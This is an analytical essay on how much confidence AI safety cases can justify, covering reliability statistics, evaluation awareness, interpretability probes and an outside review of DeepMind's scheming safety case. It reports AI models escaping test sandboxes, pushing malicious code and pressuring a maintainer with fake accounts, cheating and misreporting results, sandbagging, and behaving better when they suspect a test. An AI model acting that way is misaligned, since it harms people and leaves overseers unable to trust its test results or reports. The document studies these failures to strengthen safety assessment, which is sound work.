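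They also reworked the seven-day example. Revision can start only after detection, and shutdown only after revision, so they read the second and third figures as conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Multiplying the figures is then exact, and gives 21.8% for the three sub-claims together, or 17% with the no-delay side-claim included. The better method therefore doesn't change the answer in this case, and getting a higher number would require better evidence about detection and shutdown.

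Bloomfield and Rushby support the new method with derivations and invented examples. Graydon and Holloway had asked for more than that, and the three tests they proposed would apply here too. Bloomfield and Rushby see the numbers as a supplement to logical review and the search for defeaters, particularly useful for deciding how much effort to save on lower-risk parts of a system. Developers of frontier AI mostly want help with the opposite problem, deciding how much assurance is enough when the harm could be catastrophic.

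Other researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) is about updating confidence while a system is running, which would suit AI models whose users and tools change after release. In Diemert and Weber's method, Certus, assessors can choose from nine named levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", instead of giving probabilities. Assessors also write a rule for each step, for example that a claim is only as credible as its weakest support.

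Practitioners have complained about the effort that methods for calculating confidence take, so Diemert and Weber estimated it. For an argument with about 350 parts, their estimates were 13 hours for Certus, 14 for a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 for one based on Dempster–Shafer theory. They assumed, without timing anybody, that each judgement about an item of evidence takes five minutes on average, and this assumption accounts for about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Five minutes may be plenty for checking that somebody signed a document, but it is very little for judging whether a test of hacking ability resembles real hacking.

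### Asking a panel of language models

All these methods start from probabilities, which in AI often have to be forecast. Barrett and colleagues wanted to use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates were close together. The final answer gave more weight to the instances that had changed their estimates least.

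The panel forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the experiment. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The humans had an advantage, because some made their last predictions more than six months after the model's training data ended.

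Good calibration is only part of good forecasting. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the events that happen from those that don't. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, which they count as a strength. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is like that of argument legs that share an assumption. Nobody could score the panel on these eight defeaters either, because nobody knows the right answers.

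This was an early experiment with a small model that is now well out of date. Current models may forecast much better, and a panel could include models from different companies, or human experts, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. It is harder to find questions that resemble those in a safety case and whose answers somebody will eventually learn. One such question might be whether a company follows its shutdown protocol in unannounced drills.

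### Does the exercise help anyway?

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that nobody should trust the absolute confidence value for a whole case, but they say that calculating it can improve the case. Many people who use numbers in other fields would say the same. The claim is plausible, but Barrett and colleagues did not compare safety cases before and after the calculation, or with cases whose authors had spent the time on something else.

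In one example, using the product rule meant asking whether the premises were independent. This showed that the same people and budget might be responsible for detection, revision and shutdown, so one shortage of staff could delay all three. Checking the logic would not raise this question, because a valid argument needs every premise to be true to establish its conclusion, whether the premises fail separately or together.

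Bloomfield and Rushby give another example, about a program that judges whether software has passed its tests. They built a Bayesian network in which a faulty system had a 33% chance of passing. When they added a requirement that the specification be easy to test against, the chance fell to 13%. The network helped them find the weak part of the argument, but they say the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that informal reasoning could have led to the same improvement.

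Numbers can also do damage when they reach executives, who didn't calculate them and may not know how shaky they are. Bloomfield and Rushby mention two American disasters, one where a number would have helped and one where numbers misled people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number would have exposed the misunderstanding. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend including a quantified confidence level in the summary that executives see, next to ratings of the evidence and the argument.

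An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case and give it to two groups of teams. One group would estimate and combine probabilities, and the other would spend the same number of hours looking for defeaters. If the first group found more of the flaws, or different ones, estimating probabilities would be worthwhile even if nobody used the final figure.

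## What test results can show about a deployed AI system

Numbers are more reliable when they concern a single testable claim, such as how often a model does something dangerous under stated conditions. Statisticians and software engineers worked out decades ago how much a series of tests can show about such a claim, but their results depend on assumptions, several of which don't hold for general-purpose AI.

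### Counting clean trials

Suppose testers run a model through n independent trials and never see the failure they are looking for. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p, the testers look for the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

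p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that confidence level, testers need 300 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers would need about 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

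If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 trials would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

A tiny failure rate in testing can still mean many failures in use. If a product handles 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every million, it fails 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are successful cyberattacks.

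### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at the same problem in terms of time. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who has no other information about it. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is:

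t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is only 9%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini think the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they conclude that nobody can show by testing that a system meets it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993. They also found that using knowledge of a program's structure would still require more testing than anyone could do. For instance, engineers can have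 separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote one another. But they then have to show that the versions rarely fail together, even though inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the rare ones remain. In one set of data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so only failure-free operation since the last fix counts towards the limit on the failure rate. An AI developer who retrains a model after a bad result has the same problem, because the earlier clean tests were of a different model.

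### What prior evidence adds

Someone who has good reason to trust a system before testing it can draw a stronger conclusion from the results. Later researchers developed a cautious way to calculate this, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an engineer has analysed a design and is 90% sure that it contains no fault of the relevant kind. She doesn't know how often a fault would cause failures if there were one, so she assumes the rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. After any number of trials without failure, she can still be at least 97% sure that the system will complete the same number again without failure. If she was only 50% sure at the start, the figure is 83%.

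The prediction improves so much because a frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for another period of the same length. But the engineer must justify her initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially believe this before testing starts.

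A good record with similar products is one possible justification. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly uses experience with earlier models as one of four supports for the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Under the formula, ten earlier models without the problem would give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next model is also free of it. Even this figure assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and that Anthropic would have noticed the problem in the old ones.

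Reliability figures can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can calculate them in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such figures, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. An AI developer could make good use of a 1% limit on a narrow function, such as a filter that blocks one type of request.

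### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. Testers who write ten scenarios and run 30 rewordings of each have 300 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they have closer to ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The trials must also come from the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to test in one environment and predict failures in another. A general-purpose model has a different environment for each user, and people connect it to new tools after release. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and they may make more attempts than testers did. If a safeguard fails on one attempt in 1,000, a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably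 see no failures, while an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Finally, somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens. If graders notice only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support a limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. A failure is usually obvious in a program that shuts down a reactor, but it may not be in an AI agent that has worked for hours and written its own account of what it did. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which an automated grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The grader at first seemed wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

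Developers can also overlook failures in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

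This is a much better search, and finding all four known incidents is some evidence that it works, though weak evidence because there were only four. By the same reasoning that gives the rule of three, a scan that misses up to 53% of incidents would still find all four at least 5% of the time. Hiding a few hundred artificial incidents in the transcripts would give a much tighter limit on the share missed, provided the artificial incidents resembled real ones.

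### From a score to a claim

An estimate of how often a model fails a test, however accurate, describes only the model's performance on that test. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A set of hacking tasks has good construct validity if the scores reflect hacking ability rather than, for example, familiarity with published solutions.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, argues that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, much as Forrester thought a model's validity depends on its purpose. The guide distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which people can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. A reader should work out which of the two a claim concerns, state the claim exactly, and then ask whether the evidence supports it. A high arithmetic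 score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent.

The cybersecurity template connects a comparison with an apprentice, which concerns a criterion, to the ability to give attackers serious help, which is a construct. A reviewer could accept every score and still reject the side-claim that makes this connection.

The Stanford guide is mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but safety cases often have the opposite problem. An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous, so a test that understates the model's abilities helps the developer. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether a test is more likely to overstate or understate those abilities.

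Cheating can make a model's test score too high or too low, depending on how graders treat it, and a summary of the results may not mention the grading rule. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests and found that every model did so some of the time. If nobody notices the cheating, the score overstates the model's hacking ability, which is a safe error when the safety case argues that the model lacks that ability. But if graders count each cheating attempt as a failure, the score may understate the model's ability, because nobody learns whether it could have solved the task honestly.

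Results from a test with good construct validity may still not transfer to another setting. Short coding tasks might accurately measure whether a model respects access limits during such tasks, but the same model could behave differently after two days of work on a failing project, with other agents depending on it. The most direct check is to predict from the tests how often something will happen in use, then count how often it does. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial software for which developers had done this successfully. AI developers could do it for common and fairly harmless failures, but validating a forecast of catastrophes this way would risk letting them happen.

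### When the model suspects a test

It is especially doubtful that test results will carry over to deployment if a model can tell that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that, in the institute's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

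The 3.1% does support the claim that Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 in those scenarios. It also refutes any claim that Mythos 5.2 never does so. If Anthropic had used 1,000 scenarios, the margin of error would put the rate for scenarios of that kind between about 2% and 4%, so chance can't explain the improvement over 39%, but it could easily explain the difference from Opus 5.5.

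A rate of 3.1% in testing does not support the claim that Mythos 5.2 would go outside its limits 3.1% of the time in real use, or that its underlying tendency to do so has fallen to a twelfth of what it was. The result alone cannot rule out an extreme case in which the model suspects a test in 92% of the scenarios and always behaves well in those. In the other 8%, it behaves exactly as Mythos 5 did and goes outside the sandbox 39% of the time. The overall rate would then be 0.08 × 0.39, or 3.1%.

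The 96% does not show that this happened, because it comes from different tests and because considering that one *might* be in a test is weaker than believing it. People who suspect that a shop assistant is watching them mostly don't steal, but most of them wouldn't have stolen anyway. To judge the 3.1%, a reviewer needs to know how the model would have behaved without the suspicion.

If an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well in it, more tests of the same kind would not help distinguish it from a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether there are 300 clean trials or three million. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the finding encouraging but not enough to conclude that the models would never attempt sabotage in real conditions, because they might have recognised the tests and because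 it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Researchers can vary how obvious it is that a model is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. peralice added one sentence to the start of a test on which models often cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did exploit a weakness in the scoring of a more ordinary programming task.

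This is some of the most direct evidence that a recent model's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence could also discourage cheating by making clear that the task is part of a benchmark and that cheating would spoil the measurement. Comparing it with a sentence that simply asks for honest work would help to separate the two explanations.

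In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator program with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript. A judge model then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

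Believing that a situation is simulated may make a model behave worse rather than better. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

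Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the test was simulated. That seems right, since in the original incident that belief was false and did not protect anybody. Bad behaviour in a test shows that the model will act this way at least when it thinks its actions have no real consequences, and it may wrongly think so in deployment. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because it might depend on the model having noticed the test.

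UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement since. Both explanations predict fewer attacks in the replays, so the replays alone can't distinguish between them.

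Incidents outside a test's intended limits can affect a risk assessment more than many clean results within them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the recent rise in the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not use a formula to derive the new rating from those incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's risk assessments come down to "vibes" once the data have been collected. He adds that the decisions are usually good, and he tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for misalignment.

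Testers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. Anthropic added measures for this to Petri, its automated auditing tool. Realism helps only while testers can stay ahead of models, which are getting better at recognizing tests. Developers also now use the models themselves to help build tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations, so a misaligned model could in principle sabotage the tools meant to catch it.

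### Looking inside the model

If a safe model and an unsafe one would behave identically in every available test, a reviewer needs another kind of evidence. For this reason, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. Evaluators can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or study its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations mean.

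Written reasoning is the easier of the two to use, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked across UK AISI's pre-release tests several properties that overseers depend on, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a fresh check for each new model.

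#### Measuring and suppressing suspicion

A model might behave well in a test only because it noticed the test. Its activations can help researchers check for this. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the situation from the model's activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can detect a model's awareness of being tested. Using a probe avoids having to ask the model, which might answer unreliably or become suspicious because of the question.

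A probe can show that a model distinguishes tests from real use, but not whether the distinction affects its behaviour. Researchers can check this with activation steering. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "this is a test", then rerun the same scenario while pushing the activations the opposite way. If the model behaves as well as before, it is less likely that it behaved well because it suspected a test. If it behaves worse, the original result overstated its safety. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's study of a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better for this purpose than more complex methods.

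This is more useful to a safety case than another thousand ordinary tests because it addresses a specific defeater, but it needs its own side-claims. Pushing a model's activations may make it behave oddly for reasons unrelated to suspicion, so researchers should compare the result with that of an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The push may also remove only part of the suspicion.

Construct validity matters here too. A researcher who finds the "test" direction by comparing artificial prompts with real ones may have found a direction for stilted writing instead. The 43% in Anthropic's audits also depends on how a judge model interprets an investigator program's findings. That figure would be more informative if Anthropic published how often the procedure gives the right answer on models that researchers had deliberately trained to suspect, or not to suspect, that they are being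 tested.

#### How good are the detectors?

Researchers can test a detection method by hiding a problem and seeing whether others find it. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four other teams without telling them the objective. The model tried to please the reward models that developers use to score answers during training, even through behaviours that people would not want, and Anthropic reports that it had learned 52 of these. Three of the four teams worked out the objective, using interpretability, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. That is a good result for a new technique, but with only four teams, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The successful teams also combined several methods, so the result is stronger evidence for auditing as a whole than for interpretability.

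A detection rate measured on planted problems may be too high for natural ones, and this matters most when the detector finds nothing. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. An alarm is then 16 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and the absence of an alarm is nearly five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (0.95/0.20). If the detector catches only 40% of natural cases, the first ratio falls to 8 and the second to about 1.6, so the absence of an alarm is hardly evidence of safety. A developer can still learn a great deal from an alarm raised by a mediocre detector, but the safety case relies mostly on the absence of alarms.

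UK AISI researchers saw a drop of this sort when they tried to detect sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, they were surprised by how much detection got worse when they moved to a larger model and a harder task, both for methods that used activations and for methods that used only the model's output. Probes also did worse, though not uniformly, on models trained to sandbag than on models instructed to do so. In records of past tests across many models, the researchers found no evidence of sandbagging, but some awareness of being tested and some partial refusals. Because the detectors performed so unevenly, this lack of evidence should reassure a reviewer only a little.

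#### Knowledge of the design

It once seemed that interpretability might let researchers understand a trained model as well as engineers understand flight software. A developer could then begin testing with a justified prior, and a feasible number of clean trials would support much stronger conclusions.

A full explanation of how neural networks work now looks distant. Lindsey describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term plan to produce one, which has proved difficult, towards work that may help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for methods that it can check on today's models. Both teams changed course partly because they saw practical uses for partial knowledge. But partial knowledge of a few internal signals cannot supply the kind of prior that a design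 review gives an aircraft engineer.

Anthropic has had more success with natural language autoencoders, a method that trains Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Detectors that read a model's activations could still be valuable as a second line of argument, because they might find an ability that the model hides in behavioural tests. This argument assumes that the detector works on the model being assessed. The sandbagging results suggest that developers should check this assumption again for every new model, using planted problems as hard to find as the ones they fear.

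## An outside team's review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Outsiders published a critical review of it in April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers applied Assurance 2.0, the step-by-step method, to a developer's own argument instead of an invented one. Lead author Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 paper containing the seven-day shutdown example, and co-author Robin Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0.

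### The argument

The safety case is part of a paper by Phuong and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness means the ability to work out relevant details of one's own deployment and use them. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
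- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument is logically valid. Phuong and colleagues set a high bar for stealth by comparing models with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to hide its actions as well as those people could.

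They supported the second premise with 16 tests. In the five stealth tests, the model has to do something underhand without getting caught. In one, it plays a customer support agent who can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while an overseer looks for cheating. In the eleven situational awareness tests, the model usually has to notice and remove a limit on itself, for instance by turning off a swear-word filter so that it can write an angry email.

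According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind's technical report, the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. It failed all 50 attempts at each of eight awareness tests, which by the rule of three puts its success rate on each below about 6%. It did better at stealth, succeeding about 44% and 35% of the time on two tests, similar to the human rates. DeepMind concluded that the model was not capable enough to seriously undermine human control.

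### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

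After studying the method, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. In the structured checks that followed, the team asked what the case covered and what system it was about. Two members each took one branch of the argument, searched every step for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Two members also weighed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends to counter authors' confirmation bias.

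They also praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### An unclear claim about an unclear system

The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's argument addresses only harm through scheming, but the claim also covers a misaligned model that does damage openly. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim relies heavily on oversight that the paper barely describes.

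Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind researchers had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to assess the claim, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

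They also could not tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and the software that lets it act. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. These differences matter because a deployment can supply what a model lacks. For example, a model that could never work out the layout of a company's network doesn't need to if an engineer has pasted the network documentation into its prompt.

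The reviewers sketched a typical deployment with eleven components and said that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. This criticism is a little unfair, because DeepMind ran the model inside software that helped it plan and reflect. But the tests mostly ran in single sessions, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of work.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

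The reviewers tested the first premise by looking for people who had caused great harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a change that the ordinary checks did not stop.

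The CrowdStrike outage refutes a supporting claim in DeepMind's diagram, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. DeepMind could answer that both were accidents and that its claim concerns deliberate harm. But a saboteur could make a change that looks like an honest mistake, which might take very little stealth. The accidents don't show whether a model could deliberately find such a change. One of the counter-cases mentions a closer match, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who hid enormous unauthorised positions from his managers.

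DeepMind claimed that severe harm requires situational awareness and labelled its evidence for this "expert consensus". The reviewers read the two papers it cited and found that one, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in the way its developers reward it.

The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to argue that the model lacks *both* abilities. DeepMind argues only that it lacks at least one, which is easier to support with tests. If a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks each ability, and treats the two questions as independent, she can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one but only 64% confident that it lacks both. But DeepMind must then defend the stronger premise that severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers think a model with only one could cause severe harm, and the stricter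 argument would still work in that case. Neither argument covers harm that requires neither ability, such as a careless change to a critical system.

### Grading the evidence in words

For each claim, the two members who weighed the test results considered how likely those results would be if the claim were true, compared with if it were false. Instead of expressing this as a number, called a likelihood ratio, they chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

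| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

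The evidence supports narrow claims about the tests better than it supports the claims that matter to deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the same insight, that the model must edit a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In one, the model must cover its tracks, and in the other, it must get forbidden content past a monitor.

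The reviewers said they did not publish point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment. Overlap alone can make a precise figure meaningless. Suppose a model fails all eleven awareness tests, and each failure is twice as likely if the model lacks situational awareness as if it has it. Someone who treats the tests as independent gets a combined ratio of 2^11, or 2,048, and moves from 50% confidence that the model lacks situational awareness to over 99.9%. Someone who counts the eleven tests as only three independent ones gets a ratio of 8 and moves from 50% to 89%.

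Grading evidence in words is still subjective, though, and can hide mistakes that a number would expose. The reviewers found only moderate support for the claim that the model fails the awareness tests, although the model had failed all 50 attempts at eight of them. A reviewer who had to estimate how likely those failures would be if the claim were false would probably have said "almost impossible", and so given a very high ratio. The lower grade makes sense if the claim means that the model would fail however skilfully people prompted it, but then the claim needs rewording. The reviewers also describe two of the stealth tests inconsistently. In their detailed assessment, they say these tests reveal little about stealth either way, but in a counter-case they treat them as weak evidence against DeepMind.

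The two members found the weighing valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if time permits. It is unclear whether "outputs" means the verbal grades or numbers they had tried out privately, so this is weak evidence against numbers. Their experience does fit the view that people learn more from making such an assessment than from its result. The finding DeepMind could use was that nine tests were nearly the same, which it can act on without a grade.

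The team did not try to assess confidence in the whole case, because too many defeaters were still unanswered.

### The three counter-cases

A developer given a list of defeaters may fix small faults one at a time. Reviewers who write a counter-case have to explain how the faults together undermine the conclusion, and they expose their own reasoning to criticism. The reviewers don't argue in any of the three counter-cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

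The first one gives six reasons why the tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities, any one of which, if strong enough, is meant to be sufficient. The most serious is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which DeepMind had acknowledged as a possibility but did not rule out. A model with some situational awareness could then deliberately fail the tests designed to detect that awareness. Another reason is that testing behaviour alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that such a system needs. This is a good objection to relying only on such tests, but it would apply to any safety case of this kind, so it gives DeepMind little help in improving this one.

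The second counter-case is against the comparison between models and employees. A model works faster than people can check, and its copies may all make the same mistake at once. Human overseers get tired, trust the system more as it proves useful, and can be misled by its arguments. DeepMind's own results support the last point. In one of the stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

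According to the third, no set of test results is enough without evidence about the organisation. Developers keep updating their models, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. A model that helps write code inside the company could tamper with the software that evaluates it. And a company under commercial pressure might weaken its oversight. Aviation and nuclear regulators routinely ask for this kind of evidence. DeepMind may have had it, but did not publish it with the paper.

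### Research paper or basis for release?

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, which they consulted, called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them. If the safety case was only research, several of the reviewers' objections are much weaker, because a research paper isn't expected to include a hazard log or a plan for controlling software updates.

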